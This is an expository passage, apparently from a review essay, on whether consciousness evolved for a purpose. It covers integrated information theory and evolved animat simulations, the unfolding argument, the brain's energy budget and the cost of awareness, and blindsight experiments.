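Tononi and Koch propose that integrated information theory explains why people can lose most of the cerebellum, which holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, and become unsteady and slur their speech without reporting any loss of experience. Supporters of the theory point out that the cerebellum is wired as many small circuits with few loops between them. Experiments with magnetic pulses also support the theory. When researchers stimulate the cortex of people who are awake, the electrical response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In people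 in deep sleep or under anaesthetic, the response stays local and looks much the same at every electrode. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find these results encouraging but note that weaker versions of the theory, and arguably the workspace theory too, can account for them.

They also stress that nobody has ever computed Φ for a real physical system. Part of the difficulty is the number of ways to divide a system into groups. Ten units can be divided in 115,975 ways, and even the worm *C. elegans* has hundreds of nerve cells. Biologists therefore cannot check whether animals with higher Φ leave more offspring, and the evidence about evolution comes from simulated creatures with a few units.

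### Why loops might pay

An engineer designing a brain would probably build separate modules, each with its own job, because they are easier to plan and repair. Natural selection needs no plan, and Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) argue in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* that it should depend more on how much a brain can do with the cells and connections it has.

Albantakis and colleagues argue that an integrated network does more with the same hardware for two reasons. First, its units can act in combination as well as singly. Four units give 15 possible mechanisms: four single units, six pairs, four triples and one group of four. The researchers count a combination only if it constrains the network's past and future in a way that its members do not separately, and they call each mechanism that passes this test a "concept". Second, loops help with memory. Signals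 that circulate among a few units can preserve a trace of the past, whereas in a network that runs one way, a signal is gone after it passes through the last layer.

An animal with a small brain should therefore do better with loops if its environment requires it to remember things. Albantakis and colleagues say that if consciousness is integrated information, such an advantage would give "a plausible account of why and how consciousness evolved".

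### Catching and avoiding blocks

They tested this on "animats", simulated creatures with two sensors, two motors for moving left and right, and up to four hidden units between the sensors and motors. Each unit was a logic gate that was either on or off. The animat sat at the bottom of a world 16 squares wide, and blocks fell toward it from a height of 36 squares, drifting one square sideways at each step. It had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The animat was three squares wide with a sensor at each end, so only a block at least three squares wide could switch on both sensors at once.

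Each run began with 100 animats whose units had no connections. Every animat faced 128 blocks. The program then picked the parents of the next generation at random, with odds that rose by 2% for each block handled correctly, so an animat that got ten more blocks right than another was about 22% more likely to be picked. Random mutations altered the offspring's wiring and logic. After 60,000 generations, the researchers chose one animat and traced its ancestors back to the first generation, calculating Φ every 512 generations. They repeated the process 50 times for each of four tasks.

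In the easiest task, an animat could identify a block of size 3 from its sensor readings at a single step, and it needed memory only to tell which way the block was drifting. In the hardest task, it had to combine sensor readings from at least three steps.

| Catch | Avoid | Average final score | Best performers | Average rank correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | Size 3 | 94.2% | 13 lineages perfect: 7 modular, 6 integrated | 0.11 |
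| Size 1 | Size 2 | 94.0% | 22 lineages perfect: 6 modular, 16 integrated | 0.21 |
| Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 82.9% | One integrated lineage perfect for a time; best modular network 96.1% | 0.27 |
| Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 8 lineages above 90%, all integrated; best modular network 89.8% | 0.50 |

"Modular" here means that Φ was zero. A modular network could still contain units that fed back on themselves, because a single unit's memory of its own state does not count as integration in the version of the theory that Albantakis and colleagues used.

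The more memory a task required, the more the successful lineages relied on integration. Handicapping the animats in the easiest task had a similar effect. Those with only one working sensor could no longer recognise a large block at a glance, and they evolved about as much integration as animats in the hardest task. Those with only one working motor had to time their movements over several steps, and they also became more integrated. Giving sensors a 1% chance of a wrong reading made no difference on average, though the 20 lineages that coped best with it tended to have larger integrated cores.

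But on the easiest task, selection also removed integration in one lineage. The animats had an integrated brain by generation 9,216, but by generation 13,824 it had become modular again and their score had jumped. They later reached a perfect score with Φ at zero.

Performance may not be the only reason integrated brains were common. Among all the animats that performed the easiest task perfectly, across all generations, the integrated ones behaved in 332 different ways and the modular ones in 44. If there are more integrated solutions than modular ones, random mutation will produce them more often, even when they work no better. Albantakis and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, because a varied population is more likely to include members that can cope when conditions change.

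### A maze, new rules and company

The experiment with blocks built on an earlier one in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011). The animats had six sensors, two motors and four internal units, and had to get through a series of walls, each with one door. A signal in each doorway showed which way to turn for the next door, but it vanished as soon as the animat stepped through, so the animat had to remember it. The researchers ran 64 experiments, each with 300 animats over 50,000 generations. At the end they compared six measures of how the networks handled information, and a measure of integration tracked performance best, with a rank correlation of 0.937.

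The individual networks support the argument less clearly. The best one reached 88% of the maximum score, close to the 93% of a controller the researchers wrote by hand. This evolved network steered mainly with a feed-forward circuit, in which one internal unit stored the direction of the next door by feeding back on itself. Another network used a loop between its memory and its motors and reached 74%. Edlund and colleagues also say that networks with high Φ are not easy to evolve.

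Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, tested whether integration helps animats when their environment changes. They took animats that had reached perfect scores within 30,000 generations, some integrated and some modular, and added blocks of new sizes. When the rule for the new blocks agreed with the old one, the integrated animats lost less of their score at first, recovered faster, and were still ahead 30,000 generations later. In their published abstract, Albantakis and Tononi report no such advantage when the new rules were unrelated to the old ones or reversed them. Integration seems to have helped the animats extend a skill, but not adapt to every kind of change.

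Experiments with groups of animats gave mixed results. Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020), in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, evolved groups of up to 72 animats that earned points for moving between two rooms and usually lost a few for bumping into one another. They ran each set-up 30 times for 10,000 generations, then tested the animats in groups of other sizes and in rooms with other layouts. Animats that had evolved alone scored highest in the conditions they evolved in but failed when other animats were present. Those that had evolved in half-full rooms, or in groups whose size varied, were more reliable and had more integrated brains. But animats with three sensors for walls and three for one another, instead of one of each, were more reliable still, without evolving complex, integrated brains.

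Better senses therefore took the place of integration. This matches the block result, where removing a sensor raised Φ. In these simulations, integration helps when an animat has to use memory to make up for missing information, and when it has few units to remember with. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a modular brain could in principle solve any task, given enough units and time.

Real brains also have limited numbers of nerve cells, since each cell uses energy and takes up space. But about 80% of the human brain's nerve cells are in the cerebellum, whose wiring the theory regards as unsuited to consciousness. Most cerebellar cells are tiny, so they may use little energy and space, and the cerebellum's role in timing movements may require speed more than efficiency. Even so, limits on cell numbers have evidently not pushed every part of the brain toward integration.

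### The same behaviour without the loop

A looped network can be unrolled into a feed-forward one that behaves the same way for any number of steps fixed in advance. In the two-unit network above, X copied Y and Y inverted X. Four layers of two units each can reproduce three steps of it, with each unit after the first layer taking its signal from the layer before.

| Layer | X | Y | State if both units start off |
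|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Set at the beginning | Set at the beginning | X off, Y off |
| After one step | Copies Y from the start layer | Inverts X from the start layer | X off, Y on |
| After two steps | Copies Y from the layer before | Inverts X from the layer before | X on, Y on |
| After three steps | Copies Y from the layer before | Inverts X from the layer before | X on, Y off |

Each layer ends up in the same state the loop would be in at that moment, whatever the starting state. The unrolled network has eight units instead of two, its signals only run forward, and its Φ is zero.

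When unrolled, *n* looped units running for *T* steps become *n*(*T* + 1) feed-forward units. Unrolling four hidden units over the 36 steps a block takes to fall would need 4 × 37 = 148 units, plus extra wiring to deliver each sensor reading to the right layer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every looped network has a feed-forward equivalent of this kind.

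In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this fact against integrated information theory, in an objection now called the unfolding argument. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that the structure that supposedly produces consciousness need not go with any particular behaviour, so researchers cannot test the theory directly by observing what a creature does or reports.

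Two animals that behave identically, with brains that use the same resources, will leave equally many offspring on average, even if one has a high Φ and the other has none. Selection can therefore favour the loop only for its economy. The loop needed four units and the network without it needed 148, which suggests that loops would often use fewer resources.

But a loop can sometimes be removed without adding units. Suppose that L flips at every step and that H flips whenever L was on at the previous step. If both start off, H is off for two steps, on for two, off for two, and so on, just as X was. The system still has two units, but signals between them run only from L to H. A cut in the other direction therefore changes nothing, and Φ is zero by the rules that Albantakis and colleagues used. One small drawback is that H has to combine two signals, whereas X and Y each needed only one.

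*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) constructs feed-forward counterparts that have as many states as the looped originals, and so need the same amount of memory. It concludes that Φ does not measure how efficient a computation is. Whether a loop makes a computation more efficient therefore depends on the task. In the hardest block task, no lineage evolved a modular network that scored above 89.8%, but Albantakis and colleagues could not rule out that a higher-scoring one exists with the same four hidden units.

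He and colleagues show that behaviour can completely hide integration. They compared a looped network of four units, which had an integration of 0.28 bits, to a feed-forward chain that had none. If an experimenter only sets the input and reads the output when the response is due, no number of trials can distinguish the two. Recording a single unit inside the network distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Natural selection has no equivalent of that recording, since it works only through what an animal does and the resources its brain uses.

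Their calculations pose another problem for the idea that selection could increase integration gradually. In another network, lowering one unit's reliability by about one part in ten thousand cut the measure of integration from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. A mutation could have such an effect on an animal without noticeably changing its behaviour. Supporters might reply that the network's detailed causal structure, which the theory identifies with the content of an experience, changed by only 0.02%.

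### What the theory's supporters reply

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that systems can behave identically but differ in how integrated they are. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that count coins and give the same output after every eighth coin. The networks also pass through the same sequence of overall states, but their internal causal structures differ, so according to the theory any experience they had would differ too. Supporters don't see this as a problem, because they hold that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does. Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing.

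*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects to the unfolding argument on related grounds. It compares a two-variable loop with its unrolled version and with a table that lists the right output for every history of inputs. All three produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but they work differently inside, and a theory of consciousness may reasonably treat that difference as the one that matters.

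Tononi and Koch add that the feed-forward equivalent of a looped network generally needs many more units. Behaviour is therefore a good first guide to consciousness in animals, though it is no guide in machines.

These replies protect the theory, but they limit what it can explain about evolution. If it is right, experience spread because compact brains need loops, and loops of the right kind are conscious. The animal benefits only by needing fewer cells. With enough extra cells, an animal could do without the loops and still catch the same prey and avoid the same predators, while feeling nothing. On most of the other proposals, experience helps an animal to do something, such as weighing thirst against cold.

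The animats existed only as programs on ordinary computers, so by Tononi and Koch's standard they experienced almost nothing. Animats built from real logic gates might have had a little experience, but they would have evolved in the same way.

### Is it consciousness that Φ measures?

Merker, who places consciousness in the upper brainstem, doubts that Φ is linked to experience at all. He, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf argue in *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) that Φ measures how effectively a network with specialised parts transfers information throughout itself. Because many networks do this well, they say, the theory implies that large power grids, some circuit boards, social networks and networks of genes that regulate one another in cells are conscious. They argue that the theory's supporters should have treated these consequences as evidence against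 it instead of accepting them.

Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022) reply in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* that their account of experience has "nothing to do" with information transfer, because it concerns the causes and effects that a system's parts have on one another. They add that only certain physical systems meet the theory's conditions. A high-voltage grid, for instance, might consist of many small units of integration rather than one large one, so the grid as a whole would experience nothing. Barrett and colleagues see no special problem with the idea that something like consciousness is widespread in nature.

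Gene networks are a problem for the evolutionary argument. They are full of loops, they control how cells respond to a changing environment, and they evolved by natural selection in oak trees as much as in people. If selection favours integration wherever a system has to perform many functions with limited resources, it should have favoured integrated gene networks too. Supporters can accept that a cell has some minimal experience of its own, but then the argument no longer explains why consciousness evolved in animals in particular, or why it matters more to them than to trees.

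Even if Merker and his co-authors are right, the simulations still show that selection favours well-connected networks when memory is needed and units are scarce. The philosophers Desmond and Huneman suggest that measures of integration are more naturally read as measures of agency, meaning how far a creature acts as a unit in its own right. That reading fits the animats, whose networks became more integrated as they had to rely less on current sensor input and more on memory. It also requires no assumption about whether they felt anything.

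## Does consciousness save energy or cost it?

In the block-catching simulations, loops let a small network do more with the units it had. Similarly, if conscious brains did the same work with less energy, animals that had them would have had more left for growing and breeding. This would also meet Lacalli's demand for something that the conscious version does better. But researchers who discuss energy make three different claims, and one starts from the idea that consciousness uses a lot of energy.

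### Three claims about energy

Some researchers argue that whatever uses a lot of energy must be useful, because natural selection would otherwise have removed it. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), a review that rejects this argument, describes neuroscientists reasoning that mental activity uses a lot of energy and "thus at some level must be useful". The argument would apply to experience only if experience used extra energy. If it comes with brain activity that the animal needs anyway and uses no more energy, the energy use shows only that the activity is useful.

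Explicit statements that consciousness saves energy are few and informal. The closest is a remark in *Entropy and Cross-Level Orderliness* (2023), which connects subjective states with looped organisation and says that a system whose signals run only forward would be "extremely energy-ineffective". Like the argument about economy of units in the animats, this is an argument for loops, and it helps to explain experience only if experience comes with the loops. *On the Character of Consciousness* (2016) takes a thermodynamic view in which consciousness helps organisms use energy rather than save it, letting them "consume energy gradients more effectively than by unconscious deeds". There is much better evidence for the related claim that attention rations the brain's energy.

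Consciousness may be the phase in which an animal builds a skill, before automatic routines that use less energy take over. In *Metric-Topology Factorization*, a mathematical theory of learning, Li (2026) writes that "Fully amortized processes recede into automaticity", where "amortized" means that the brain has already worked out a solution and stored it. A learner driver thinks about the clutch because her brain is still working out how to use it. In Li's account, the brain uses most of the energy during learning, which lets it make later decisions with less.

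### What a nerve impulse costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) report in *The metabolic costs of cognition* that this share reaches about half in early childhood, when the brain is remodelling its connections. In grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most of the connections between them, signalling uses about 70% of the energy. The rest maintains the cells and their electrical charge. Regions that link different brain networks use more energy than other regions even at rest, so a global workspace built from them would take a lot of energy to maintain.

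Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how much signalling this budget allows. Nerve cells signal with impulses, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre and release chemicals onto other cells. Each impulse lets charged atoms leak across cell membranes, and the cells pump them back using ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy. Because an average cell in the human cortex makes about 17,500 contacts with other cells, Lennie estimated that one impulse uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. About half of this is used in the cells that receive the signal.

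He then estimated how much ATP the cortex has left for impulses.

| Use of energy in the cortex | ATP molecules per minute, in billions of billions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 3,400 |
| Pumping charged atoms | 1,700 |
| Pumping needed just to keep resting cells charged | 1,300 |
| Pumping left over for impulses | 390 |

The remaining 390 billion billion molecules a minute equal 6.5 billion billion a second. The pumping after one impulse uses about 2.2 billion molecules, so the cortex has enough for roughly 3 billion impulses a second. Divided among 19 billion cells, that is about 0.16 impulses per cell per second, or one every six seconds.

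A cell that is busy with a task may fire 50 times a second. Even if every other cell were silent, the energy available to the cortex would allow only about 1 cell in 312 to be busy at once. If cortical cells averaged 1.8 impulses a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and if they averaged 13, they would use more than the whole body normally does.

These figures are rough. Lennie calculated that impulses use only 13% of the cortex's energy, while Jamadar and colleagues give 70% for signalling in grey matter. If impulses used 70%, Lennie's figure for the energy each one requires would allow about 0.9 impulses a second per cell, enough for about 1 cell in 55 to be busy. Lennie's most generous assumptions gave nearly the same rate. The estimates differ about sixfold, but both allow only a small minority of cells to be strongly active together.

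Because the brain's energy supply is limited, it has to direct energy to where it is needed, and Lennie thought this helped to explain why animals have selective attention. He added that the energy budget limits the total amount of activity, not the number of tasks. Several small tasks could run at once on the energy that one large task uses. So a shortage of energy does not by itself explain why the global workspace would hold only one content at a time.

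### Attention as rationing

If attention divides up a limited supply of energy, a harder task should leave less energy for processing whatever a person is ignoring. Bruckmaier, Tachtsidis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Attention and Capacity Limits in Perception* by shining near-infrared light into the back of the head. The light let them track an enzyme that cells use to make ATP with oxygen, and so estimate the metabolic activity of cells in the visual cortex.

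Sixteen people watched a rapid series of coloured crosses. In the easy task, they pressed a key whenever they saw a red one. In the hard task, they looked for upright purple crosses and upside-down blue ones, so they had to check colour and orientation together. In half of the 25-second runs, a checkerboard flickered around the crosses, which participants were told to ignore. The checkerboard raised cell metabolism less during the hard task. In two of the five brain regions the researchers examined, it had a clear effect only during the easy task.

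A second experiment, with 18 people, used larger crosses so that the researchers could measure the response to them as well. The hard task raised the metabolism associated with the crosses and lowered that associated with the checkerboard. When both were on the screen, total metabolism was about the same in the two tasks. Rationing would produce this pattern, but the effects were statistically significant in only some regions, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in the total with so few people.

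Bruckmaier and colleagues did not ask people whether they had seen the checkerboard, so they rely on other studies to connect their results to experience. In those studies, people absorbed in a demanding task fail to notice things in plain view. A later experiment, reported in *On the coupling and decoupling of mind wandering and perception* (2023), measured experience more directly by asking people about their thoughts. A demanding visual task made their minds wander less often and made the remaining daydreams less detailed. Metabolism in the medial prefrontal cortex was also lower during those daydreams.

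The experiments suggest that what people experience depends partly on where the brain uses its energy, but they do not show that experience controls where the energy goes. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene found that attention changed the effect of unseen stimuli, so attention can act on things that people never experience. An animal without experience could therefore still benefit from an attention system that gave less energy to unimportant signals.

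*Inattentive Perception, Time, and the Incomprehensibility of Consciousness* (2022) goes further, arguing from the same limits that the brain does not have enough energy to keep processing everything in view, so most of what people perceive without attending to it probably does not depend on current activity in nerve cells. On this view, someone reading in a familiar room would use almost no energy to keep experiencing the walls and furniture. But this argument depends on the brain always running at maximum power, and it does not. Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about 50% when people went from darkness or closed eyes to rich, flickering patterns.

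### Hard thinking is cheap

Concentrating uses little extra energy, even though it feels like hard work. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during goal-directed tasks than at rest. Since the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, that adds about 1% to the body's total. Lennie cites a figure of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for a young adult's whole brain, or 4.6 grams an hour. At 5% more, an hour of concentration would use less than a quarter of a gram of extra glucose.

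Energy use in a particular region can rise much more, by up to about 50%, but other regions often use less at the same time. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* reports that the few studies of the whole brain found increases ranging from none to about 10%. Measurements of the whole body also show little or no increase. Reading in a chair uses the same energy as just sitting in it, or barely more, whereas walking slowly doubles the body's resting use. Researchers who measured professional chess players during a match found that they did not use significantly more energy than when sitting and resting, contrary to the popular belief that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments.

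This weakens the argument that consciousness must be useful because it takes energy. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it must have been useful enough for natural selection to preserve it. But an animal that already has such a brain saves little energy by not using it. The review applies this to curiosity, which has puzzled researchers because animals explore even when they expect no reward. If exploring with the mind takes almost no extra energy, even a small benefit would make up for it. Daydreaming would also take little extra energy, whether or not it did the animal any good.

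The 5% figure compares a task with rest, and people are conscious during both. A person lying in a scanner doing nothing may be planning dinner or worrying about the scan. Any energy that consciousness itself uses therefore cancels out in the comparison, so the figure doesn't measure it.

### The price of noticing

Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, tried to isolate the energy needed to become aware of one feature. They calculated it from other researchers' recordings of single nerve cells in monkeys.

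In one task, dots moved on a screen, some of them in the same direction. When 14% did so, an observer could identify the direction 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Cells in an area of the visual cortex that responds to motion fired about 20 times a second on average when all the dots moved at random, and 21.4 times, or 7% more, when 14% moved together. Impulses account for between half and three quarters of the energy a brain region uses, so the area's total use rose by 3.5% to 5.3%. The researchers did similar calculations for touch and hearing.

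| What becomes noticeable | Change in local energy use when people can just notice it | Change when they notice it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Many dots are moving the same way | Up 3.5–5.3% | Up 7–10.6% |
| A vibration on the skin is faster than the one before | Up 0.3–0.4% | Up 0.6–0.9% |
| A sequence of tones splits into two separate streams | Down 4–6% | Down 4.3–6.4% |

The changes are small because some cells fire more while others fire less. If human cells behave like the monkeys', the people who noticed more in the hearing task would have needed slightly less energy in that region.

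Schölvinck and colleagues conclude that conscious perception uses much less energy than the unconscious processing that precedes it, because randomly moving dots already raise the cells' firing rate from about 8 impulses a second in darkness to 20, a far larger increase than the one that comes with noticing a direction. But the dots were bright enough to see easily, so an observer who cannot tell which way they are going still has the experience of seeing dots, and the larger increase may support that experience too. The calculation estimates only the difference in energy use between seeing dots move randomly and seeing them drift in one direction.

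### Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Comparing conscious people with unconscious people avoids this problem. *Baseline brain energy supports the state of consciousness*, by Robert Shulman and colleagues, reports that the brain uses about 45% less energy when an anaesthetic makes someone unconscious. They propose that a high level of brain energy is "a necessary property of the conscious state", meaning a state in which a person or animal responds meaningfully to stimuli.

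The largest study of this kind, *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury* (Stender, Mortensen and colleagues, 2016), used PET to scan 131 patients with severe brain injuries and 28 healthy people. The scans used a radioactive form of glucose to show where cells were taking up sugar. Of the patients, 49 had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, also called the vegetative state, meaning they opened their eyes but showed no sign of awareness. Another 65 were in a minimally conscious state, in which patients show some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The remaining 17 had recovered beyond this state.

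Damaged brains are hard to compare, so the researchers measured each brain's glucose uptake against that of tissue in the head outside the brain. They averaged uptake across the cortex of the less damaged hemisphere, because people can be conscious with only one hemisphere. Uptake was 38% of the healthy average in the unresponsive patients, 56% in the minimally conscious ones and 63% in those who had recovered further.

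The researchers then looked for the level of metabolism that best separated unresponsive from minimally conscious patients. They found it in one group of 35 and tested it on another 79, where it classified 87% correctly. Across both groups the best cut-off was about 42% of normal, and 88% of patients fell on the expected side. Of the eleven unresponsive patients above the cut-off, eight had regained consciousness within a year and the other three had died. With these recoveries counted as successes, the cut-off correctly classified 94% of the patients in the two categories by present or returning awareness.

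That result is impressive for predicting recovery, but it is less direct evidence that consciousness requires a minimum amount of energy. The cut-off is the value that gave the fewest errors overall, and three minimally conscious patients were below it. Doctors also diagnosed the patients from their behaviour, which can miss awareness in someone who cannot move. And an injury that destroys brain tissue lowers energy use and damages many abilities at once. Stender and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that energy use causes awareness, and call a sufficient metabolic rate "necessary (but not sufficient)" for regaining it.

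Sleep clearly shows the "not sufficient" part. *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy* (Pepperell, 2018) includes figures for sleep that can be compared with those for injury and anaesthesia.

| State | Energy use compared with healthy waking | Signs of experience |
|---|---|---|
| REM sleep (with rapid eye movements) | Up to 100% | People woken from it usually report a dream |
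| Non-REM sleep | About 85% | People woken from it report dreams less often |
| Recovered beyond the minimally conscious state | 63% | Clear |
| Minimally conscious state | 56% | Limited or intermittent |
| Anaesthesia | About 55% | No response |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 38% | None at the bedside |

The researchers used different methods, so small differences in this table mean little. But a healthy person's brain in non-REM sleep uses about twice as much energy as Stender's cut-off, though the person may experience nothing. An anaesthetised person's brain uses about as much as a minimally conscious person's. The anaesthetic ketamine raises the brain's metabolism, although people on it can stop responding. They often describe vivid dreams afterwards, so ketamine may be a better example of experience without responses than of high energy use without experience.

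In each of these comparisons, much more than experience changes. Waking up also restores movement, attention, memory and the processing of sights and sounds, all of which use energy. The figures therefore measure the energy used by wakefulness and nerve cell activity, but they don't isolate the energy used by experience itself. They also provide no evidence that an animal could save energy by being conscious.

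### The amount of energy or its organisation

In *Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems* (2024), Pepperell concludes that the total amount of energy the brain uses has no clear correlation with consciousness, and argues that the way the brain organises its energy use matters instead. He starts from the fact that every physical process transfers energy between portions of matter. If the brain produces consciousness by a physical process, it must do so through the physical work its cells perform. He proposes that a nervous system becomes conscious when this work passes a critical level of both differentiation and integration, meaning that the system's parts do many different things and affect one another over a long enough period.

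His main evidence is the magnetic-pulse experiments that supporters of integrated information theory also cite. In these experiments, the brain's response is more complex when people are conscious. A study that combined this test with PET found four unresponsive patients with relatively high metabolism and complex brain responses, which suggests they may have been conscious without being able to show it.

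Pepperell says that his hypothesis would be in trouble if two nervous systems worked with equal complexity and only one was conscious. His working definition makes this hard to test. He defines consciousness as a state of awareness that is expressed in a complex behavioural or neurobiological response, so a brain with complex responses will tend to count as conscious by definition. The hypothesis is also about what produces experience, and leaves open what experience is good for. On this view, natural selection could have favoured the organisation that produces experience because that organisation helped animals to act well, with experience as a consequence.

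### Saving by practice or by shortening time

Some of the evidence about energy fits the claim that consciousness builds skills that take little energy to use. In studies that followed people over time, energy use was typically highest while they learned a new skill, and could fall to resting levels after training. One study also found that highly unpredictable images raised oxygen use in part of the brain by about 10% compared with predictable ones. These findings fit Li's theory, which leads one to expect the brain to use more energy on what it has not yet worked out. They also match the earlier observation that prefrontal activity fades as a task becomes automatic.

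However, experience and energy use could both decline with practice without one causing the other. Learning takes energy because cells have to build and change their connections, and they would have to do so even if the learner felt nothing. Any saving comes from the routine that no longer needs consciousness, so consciousness would contribute to the saving only if the brain could not have built the routine unconsciously.

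Li's account also has trouble with experiences that leave nothing to work out. A toothache that has lasted a week, or a song known since childhood, may be experienced very vividly even though it is entirely familiar. Li could reply that the toothache still requires a decision, such as whether to see a dentist, but that reply does not explain the song.

The philosopher Antonella Tramacere has suggested that experience saves energy more directly, by stretching and shrinking felt time to economise on processing. An hour on an empty motorway can seem to vanish, while a near-collision can seem to last much longer than it did. If the brain processed the dull hour coarsely and the dangerous moment in detail, it would use its energy where detail was useful.

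Brains can save energy by being less precise. When mice go hungry, cells in their visual cortex fire as often as before but use less energy by keeping their resting charge less steady. *Beyond lifespan and healthspan* (2026), which offers a theory of ageing, suggests that an older brain with less energy to spare may mark fewer distinct events, so that a period leaves less to remember and later seems shorter.

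Here a shortage of energy changes felt time, whereas Tramacere's proposal requires felt time to help save energy. A brain could process a dull hour coarsely for reasons unrelated to experience, and the hour could then seem short because little of it left a trace in memory. Researchers could test her proposal by showing people identical scenes, using an unrelated cue to make the time seem longer or shorter, and measuring whether the brain's energy use changed with felt time.

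### Networks that pay for their size

Researchers cannot rerun the evolution of brains with less energy available, but they can simulate it with artificial networks. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) used this method to compare two hypotheses about brain size. The first is that large brains evolved to help animals cope with changing conditions, and the second is that an animal can have a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less in other organs.

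Their simulated animals moved around a grid of 20 by 20 squares, looking for food and avoiding poison. Colour distinguished food from poison, but the colours changed with the seasons. Each animal lived through one to four seasons in 100 steps, depending on the experiment. It had a small neural network that it could adjust by learning during its life. Every generation had 150 animals, and the best 15 became parents of the next. Each set-up was run 20 times for 400 generations. In half of the set-ups, a bigger network used more energy at every step, which lowered the animal's chances of becoming a parent.

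Networks grew when a larger size required no extra energy, and the number of seasons did not significantly affect them. When larger networks did require more energy, evolution produced smaller ones that gathered as much food. Networks then tended to be smaller in worlds with more seasons (a rank correlation of −0.43). Animals in those worlds found less food, so they had less energy to support a large network. Heesom-Green and colleagues take this as support for the idea that energy intake limits brain size.

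They also tested whether energy constraints favoured wiring that balances separate modules with good communication between them. Networks penalised for size scored lower on this measure in most of the environments. When networks evolved with random success, size and wiring were related in much the same way, so the wiring seems to have been mostly a by-product of size.

Signals in these networks ran only from input to output, so their Φ would be zero, and Heesom-Green and colleagues do not suggest that they were conscious. The simulation shows that pressure to save energy can produce leaner networks that work just as well, without the loops that several theories connect with experience. It provides little evidence about whether loops would have saved more energy. The seasons also came in the same order in every life, so networks could evolve to prepare for them and had less need for the memory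 that favoured loops in the animats. Heesom-Green and colleagues are now testing networks with loops, which could show whether limited energy favours loops when animals have to remember.

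## What can people and animals do without consciousness?

Measurements of the brain's energy use compare states that differ in many ways at once, such as waking and sleep. Experiments on perception can make a narrower comparison, in which a person stays awake and does the same task with a stimulus they see and with one they do not. If they do equally well with both, the task does not need experience of the stimulus. If they fail only with the unseen one, experience is one possible reason for the difference.

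Adults who succeed at a task with a stimulus they don't consciously see have had a lifetime of seeing, and an animal that had never been conscious of anything might not manage the same task. Shepherd and Bayne also stress that conscious experience might improve performance without being necessary for it, so it matters how much performance differs with and without it.

### Helen and the patients who guess right

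In the 1960s the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex, from a rhesus monkey called Helen. A year later she seemed completely blind. Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, knew that the operation had spared an older pathway from the eye to the midbrain, which frogs use to see. He sat with Helen and gave her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor. A visitor might have thought her sight was normal, but when she was upset or frightened she stumbled about as if blind.

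Unlike Helen, human patients can say whether they see anything. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that people with damage to this part of the brain could point to lights they said they could not see. Weiskrantz then tested the patient DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that DB's eye movements matched the position of an unseen light only weakly, but that he pointed to it much more accurately. He could also tell an X from an O, and did better with larger figures.

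In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked a patient known as GY to judge whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field, and then to bet on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time but placed the larger bet on only about half of his correct answers, as if he often did not know he was right. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that TN, who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides, walked down a corridor and avoided every obstacle in it. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* points out that he did this without being made to guess.

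TN and Helen complicate the usual description of blindsight, in which patients do not act on what they cannot see unless an experimenter prompts them. If neither had any visual experience, then moving through a cluttered space does not require visual experience. Merker could again reply that they had a faint experience they could not report.

### Blind or cautious?

The philosopher Phillips (2021) argues that blindsight is very poor conscious vision, which patients do not report because they are cautious about what counts as seeing. He and Block disagree about whether unconscious perception exists, and they debate the problem of cautious reporting using signal detection theory, which separates how much information a person has from how readily the person reports seeing something.

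An invented example shows how large the effect of caution can be. Suppose that activity in a woman's visual system averages 0 units when nothing happens and 1 unit when a light flashes, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 unit in both cases. If she says "I saw it" only when the activity exceeds 2.5 units, she will deny seeing about 93% of the flashes. But if the light flashes at one of two moments and she has to guess which, she will be right about 76% of the time by choosing the moment with more activity. She behaves like a patient with blindsight, although both answers depend on the same signal.

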